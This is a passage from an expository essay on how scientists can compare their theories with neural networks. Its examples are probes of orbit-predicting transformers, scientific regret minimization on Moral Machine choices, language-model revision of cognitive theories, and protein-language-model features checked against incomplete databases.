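**r**(*t* + *h*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − *h*) + *h*²**a**(*t*), where **a**(*t*) = −*GM***r**(*t*)/|**r**(*t*)|³.

Here **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun, and *GM* measures the strength of the sun's gravity. A network can make the prediction from two past positions, but only if it works out the acceleration **a**, the force per unit of the planet's mass. A network that sees a hundred past positions can instead fit an ellipse to them, as Johannes Kepler did in the seventeenth century, and continue the curve.

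Linear probes suggested that the networks did just that. The table gives the approximate *R*² of the best probes.

| What the probe predicts | Network with 2 past positions | Network with 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks given more past positions also predicted better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. The better predictors therefore fit Newton's vocabulary less well. But they aren't wrong about this world, because a planet pulled only by the sun does follow an ellipse. A theory and a network can use different variables and both be correct.

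Kepler's and Newton's descriptions make different predictions when something besides the sun acts on the planet. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would perform far better in situations unlike its training data. The obvious next step is to test this.

Their results are good evidence that the design of the training caused much of the original failure, but weaker evidence that a transformer has learned Newton's law. The probes show that force can be read from the network, but not that the network uses it. The simulated sun always had the same gravity, so this network, unlike the original, never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also chose two past positions because they knew the form of Newton's law. Someone with an unproven theory could make a similar choice and get a network that agreed with the theory, but the agreement would result partly from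 that choice.

### Comparing a theory with a network instead of with noisy data

In psychology, the problem is more often in the theory than in the network. Researchers usually improve a theory by looking at the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data, but in a very large data set many of these cases are flukes. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, suggest training a network on the data and comparing the theory's predictions with the network's instead. They call this *scientific regret minimization* because it focuses on avoidable errors, meaning those in cases the network shows to be predictable.

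To see when this helps, let ζ(*x*) again be the real outcome for an input *x*, *n*(*x*) the network's prediction and η(*x*) the theory's. Let *h*(*x*) = ζ(*x*) − η(*x*) be what the theory misses, which is what the researcher would like to see. An observation is *z* = ζ(*x*) + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ². Let *e*(*x*) = *n*(*x*) − ζ(*x*) be the amount by which the network misses the truth. The two comparisons then give

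data minus theory: *z* − η(*x*) = *h*(*x*) + ε,

network minus theory: *n*(*x*) − η(*x*) = *h*(*x*) + *e*(*x*).

Each result is *h* plus something unwanted. The average square of the unwanted part is σ² when the researcher uses the data and the average of *e*² when the researcher uses the network. The network therefore gives the more accurate picture of *h* when

average of *e*(*x*)² < σ².

For example, suppose people are evenly divided over a yes-or-no question. A single answer has a variance of 0.25, and the average of *N* answers has a variance of 0.25/*N*. With 100 answers per question, the network must typically be within 5 percentage points of the true share to be worth using. With 2,500 answers, it must be within 1 point. The method is most useful when the data cover many questions with few answers to each.

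Nobody can measure *e* directly, because that would require knowing the truth. Agrawal and colleagues started using the network once it predicted better than the theory. This is a different standard, since it shows only that the average of *e*² is smaller than the average of *h*². A researcher who can estimate σ² from repeated observations can check the condition more directly. The network's average squared error on new data is the average of *e*² plus σ², so the condition holds if that error is below 2σ².

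Agrawal and colleagues' own condition has an extra term:

average of [2*h*(*x*)*e*(*x*) + *e*(*x*)²] < σ².

The term vanishes if the errors of the theory and the network are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the condition can be misleading. Suppose the network makes exactly the same mistakes as the theory, so that *e* = −*h*. The left side is then minus the average of *h*². This is never above σ², so the condition holds. But the network and the theory agree everywhere, so we learn nothing from comparing them. This could easily happen when the theory has shaped the training data, as it did for networks trained on radiologists' knee grades.

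### What the moral dilemmas added

Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill. They used 15.2 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory assigned a value to each kind of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, and added up the values on each side. It then applied one penalty to a side if saving it meant swerving and another if the pedestrians on that side were crossing illegally. The theory had 22 adjustable numbers and the network had more than 3,000.

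The biggest disagreement between theory and data concerned a car heading for four people, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. Of 649 participants, 99.4 percent let the people die, while the theory predicted 11.5 percent and the network predicted 16.8 percent. In 44 similar dilemmas the observed share was between 11.3 and 25.5 percent, so Agrawal and colleagues attributed the 99.4 percent figure to noise.

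Ordinary sampling noise can't explain this result. If the network's prediction was right, the standard error for 649 people is about 1.5 percentage points, and the result is more than fifty standard errors from the prediction. A fault in the records seems more likely. The network was useful here because it had learned from many similar dilemmas, but smoothing across them could also hide a real exception.

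The biggest disagreements between the theory and the network were more informative. In these cases, a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. Most participants swerved to save the person, as the network predicted. The theory often predicted the opposite, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle that people come before animals, whatever the circumstances.

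The next group of disagreements suggested a preference for the young over the old. This contrast and the previous one were among six that the experiment's designers had built in, so the team added the other four, which concerned sex, fitness, social status and the number of people. Later rounds added finer distinctions, such as one for pregnant women, and combinations of up to three factors. After four rounds, the theory's accuracy on new dilemmas had risen from 75.6 to 76.8 percent, the same as the network's. Even someone who knew the majority's choice in every dilemma would have been right only 80.4 percent of the time, so the gain is larger than it looks.

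The theory now performs as well as the network, which shows that it includes most of what the network had found. These findings could still be false, so the team tested three of them in preregistered experiments, recording their predictions before collecting data from 2,086 new participants.

- People choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 percent less often than other humans. The difference was significant in all 18 comparisons.
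- People were more forgiving of children who crossed illegally alone than of children who did so with an adult. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons that should have shown no difference showed none.
- When there was no crossing signal, people treated a man facing a woman, or a large person facing an athlete, almost as if he or she were crossing illegally, provided the car was heading for that person. They gave the woman or the athlete more benefit of the doubt. All eight predictions held.

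These experiments are much stronger evidence than the improved fit, because their results could have gone against the new theory, and in two comparisons they did. But the experiments used the same kind of dilemma on a screen, so they show only how people answer such questions, which may differ from how people would behave on a road.

### Letting a language model revise the theory

The slow part of this method is finding a pattern in the disagreements and turning it into a new piece of theory. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, used a language model, Qwen3-32B, for this step. Their reference network was Centaur, a large language model that an earlier project had trained on choices from many psychological experiments.

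The task was to judge which of two imaginary products was better, using approvals from four experts who were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time. Binz and colleagues started from three standard theories. In one, people count approvals equally. In another, they weight each approval by the expert's reliability. In the third, called *take-the-best*, they follow the most reliable expert who prefers one product to the other.

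A program fitted the theory to each participant and picked out the choices whose log-likelihood was more than 0.05 higher under Centaur than under the theory. For example, if Centaur gave a participant's actual choice a probability of 0.80 and the theory gave it 0.70, the difference was ln(0.80/0.70) = 0.13, so the program picked out that choice. Qwen3 then received these choices with the theory's code and rewrote the code. The cycle ran five times.

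Many of the revised theories gave the most reliable expert an adjustable amount of extra weight. Suppose this expert prefers product A and the other three prefer product B. With weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, B wins by 2.1 to 0.9. If the top expert's weight rises above 2.1, A wins, as it would under take-the-best. The same formula can therefore describe people who weigh all the evidence, people who follow the best expert and people in between.

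Binz and colleagues scored the theories with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The revised theories averaged 80.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur, and the best scored 71.7. That best score is probably too favourable, because it was picked from thirty runs scored on the same choices that guided the revisions. The method flags only choices that Centaur predicts better than the theory does, so it can't reveal where Centaur is wrong. Unlike Agrawal and colleagues, the team didn't test its additions in a new experiment.

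*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes *DisCo*, a newer system of this kind. On a planning task, *DisCo* started from a model that guessed at random and largely rediscovered mechanisms that psychologists already knew, which is a useful check that such a search can find a known answer. When it started from the best existing theory, which mixes planning ahead with learning from reward, it added a rule for switching that depends on the last outcome.

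All of this assumes that the network is a fair standard of comparison. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models of different sizes on Centaur's data, which cover 160 experiments. For new participants in those experiments, the eight models they could compare most fairly had average errors between 0.509 and 0.537, close to Centaur's. On eighteen experiments of new kinds, the same eight models' errors ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and only three of the fourteen models beat the best language model that had not been trained on such data. Oh and Gobet conclude that these networks are a trustworthy standard for the kinds of experiment in their training data but have not been validated for other kinds.

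Critics have also suggested that Centaur relies on habits in a person's earlier choices instead of the task, because much of its accuracy survived when they removed the instructions or kept only the past choices. Oh and Gobet tested this with their own models by hiding the content of the questions and feedback but keeping the format. The models lost 75.7 percent of what they had learned and performed below chance, so past choices alone can't explain their success. The product task suits Centaur well because its training data seem to include other participants in the same experiment. A psychologist with a truly new kind of experiment would have much less reason to prefer the network to the theory.

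### When the database lacks the label

In biology, the reference theory is often a database of labels, which may be incomplete. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2, a network trained on the amino-acid sequences of proteins. They used sparse autoencoders to split each layer's activations into 10,240 features, and compared the features with labels in Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a known concept well.

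One feature responded to a single amino acid in a short pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix pattern for the remaining protein, although the feature was wrong about it by Swiss-Prot's labels. A second feature pointed to a missing label for a type of protein-cutting enzyme, and InterPro's data again supported this.

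In both cases, the most likely explanation is that Swiss-Prot lacked a label. But the InterPro match shows only that the pattern is somewhere in the protein, not that it is where the feature responded. InterPro also finds such patterns mainly by comparing sequences, so its agreement isn't a laboratory result. Simon and Zou's third example, a feature that suggests where certain enzymes bind a sugar compound, has no such support yet, and they say it needs further validation.

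Missing labels lower a feature's score even when the feature is right. Suppose a feature responds to 100 sites, all real, but the database lists only 60 of them. Its precision, the share of its responses that match a listed site, is 0.6. Even if it responds to every listed site, its F₁ score is 2 × 0.6 × 1/(0.6 + 1) = 0.75 instead of 1.

Labels that are too broad have a similar effect. Another ESM-2 feature responded to two particular positions in a region hundreds of amino acids long. Every position it responded to had the label, but it covered only 1.1 percent of the labelled positions. When Simon and Zou counted regions instead of positions, its coverage rose to 100 percent.

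In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how missing labels affect probes of Boltz-1, a network that predicts proteins' three-dimensional structures. They probed the same activations for two common shapes, helices and strands, using two sets of labels. Swiss-Prot labels only regions that scientists have studied in experiments, while a program called DSSP labels every position from the protein's structure.

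| Shape | F₁ with DSSP labels | F₁ with Swiss-Prot labels | Apparent errors that DSSP counts as correct | Share of unlabelled positions with this shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.85 | 0.41 | 90% | 36% |
| Strand | 0.83 | 0.33 | 61% | 10% |

Most of the apparent errors were therefore missing labels, but about four in ten of those for strands remained errors. As the last column shows, a probe that marked unlabelled positions at random would have seemed right about helices 36 percent of the time. A single confirmed case can therefore be luck, especially if a researcher searched thousands of features to find it. DSSP's labels could also be wrong, since the structures came from AlphaFold, another network. Jedryszek and colleagues recommend controlling for missing labels where possible and seeking independent validation for claims about unlabelled features.

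A systematic search is better evidence than a hand-picked example. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) checked features against more than twenty sources of labels and compared the local structures of the proteins that activated them. They identified at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies proteins by structure. But only 615 of the 10,240 features activated on consistently similar structures in little-studied proteins, so there is not yet the same reason to trust most of the features.

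Language models can now describe features that no database covers. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 has described all 16,384 features of one set. Simon and Zou checked similar descriptions by using them to predict how strongly a feature would respond to new proteins, and found a median correlation of 0.72 between the predicted and actual responses. This tests whether a description fits the network, so a description could pass and still be wrong about what the protein does.

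### Choosing evidence from outside

The cheapest outside evidence is *held-out prediction*, which uses real outcomes that played no part in fitting the theory or the network. The researcher should concentrate on inputs for which the two disagree. Suppose that their predictions differ by *d*, the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the network is right. The theory's squared error then exceeds the network's by *d*² on average, with a standard deviation of 2*d*σ. For the difference to reach two standard errors, the researcher needs about

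*N* = 16σ²/*d*² observations.

If the theory's and the network's predictions of how far the robot vacuum cleaner will roll differ by 1.6 centimetres, and the noise is 2 centimetres, 25 runs are enough to tell which is better under the conditions tested. If they differ by half as much, it takes 100 runs. Better predictions don't show that the theory or network behind them has the right variables, since the orbit network made excellent predictions without them.

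Even this test can't show that the theory is wrong if the outcomes were calculated from the theory. Suppose the rolling distances in the robot's log were calculated from speed using the theory's formula. The theory's predictions would then always match the log, and someone would have to measure the actual distances with a tape to test them. The researcher needs an *outcome defined outside the theory*, as patients' reports of pain were for the knee grade.

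*Independent records* can show that a suspected variable exists. If the network seems to distinguish parts of the floor that the theory treats alike, an old carpet invoice would be evidence that the parts really differed. The record should come from someone who used neither the theory nor the network, and the researcher should check how often such a record would agree with the network by chance. Two databases that copied a label from the same paper count as one record.

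A *new experiment* can show whether the carpet itself slows the robot. Records can't, because the carpeted part of the room may also slope. The researcher lays a carpet over the tiles, runs the robot at the same speed and sees whether it stops sooner. This is usually the slowest and most expensive test, so it makes sense to save it for disagreements that the other tests haven't resolved.

The equivalent test for proteins is to change one amino acid in the laboratory. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a language model to predict protein structures and answer questions about what proteins do. They kept the human protein TMEM68 and its close relatives out of the training on functional sites. In 2023, laboratory scientists had shown that TMEM68 makes fat molecules and that it stops when they change its 130th amino acid. When Lu and colleagues erased that position from the model's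 record of the protein, the model's probability that TMEM68 is an enzyme fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Erasing any of 24 other positions made almost no difference.

Lu and colleagues say this is one selected case and not a discovery, because comparison with related enzymes would have pointed to the same position. Their wider check of 369 enzymes was less encouraging, since erasing the known active sites affected the model's answers much less than erasing the positions that received the most attention.

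Experiments can also count against the network. Biologists had hoped that networks trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells would reveal which genes control which. Posner and colleagues cite an analysis in which the networks' internal patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate one another. In another study, the networks predicted the effects of altering a gene no better than simpler methods did. If such a network conflicts with an established account of gene regulation, the conflict alone gives biologists little reason to revise the account.
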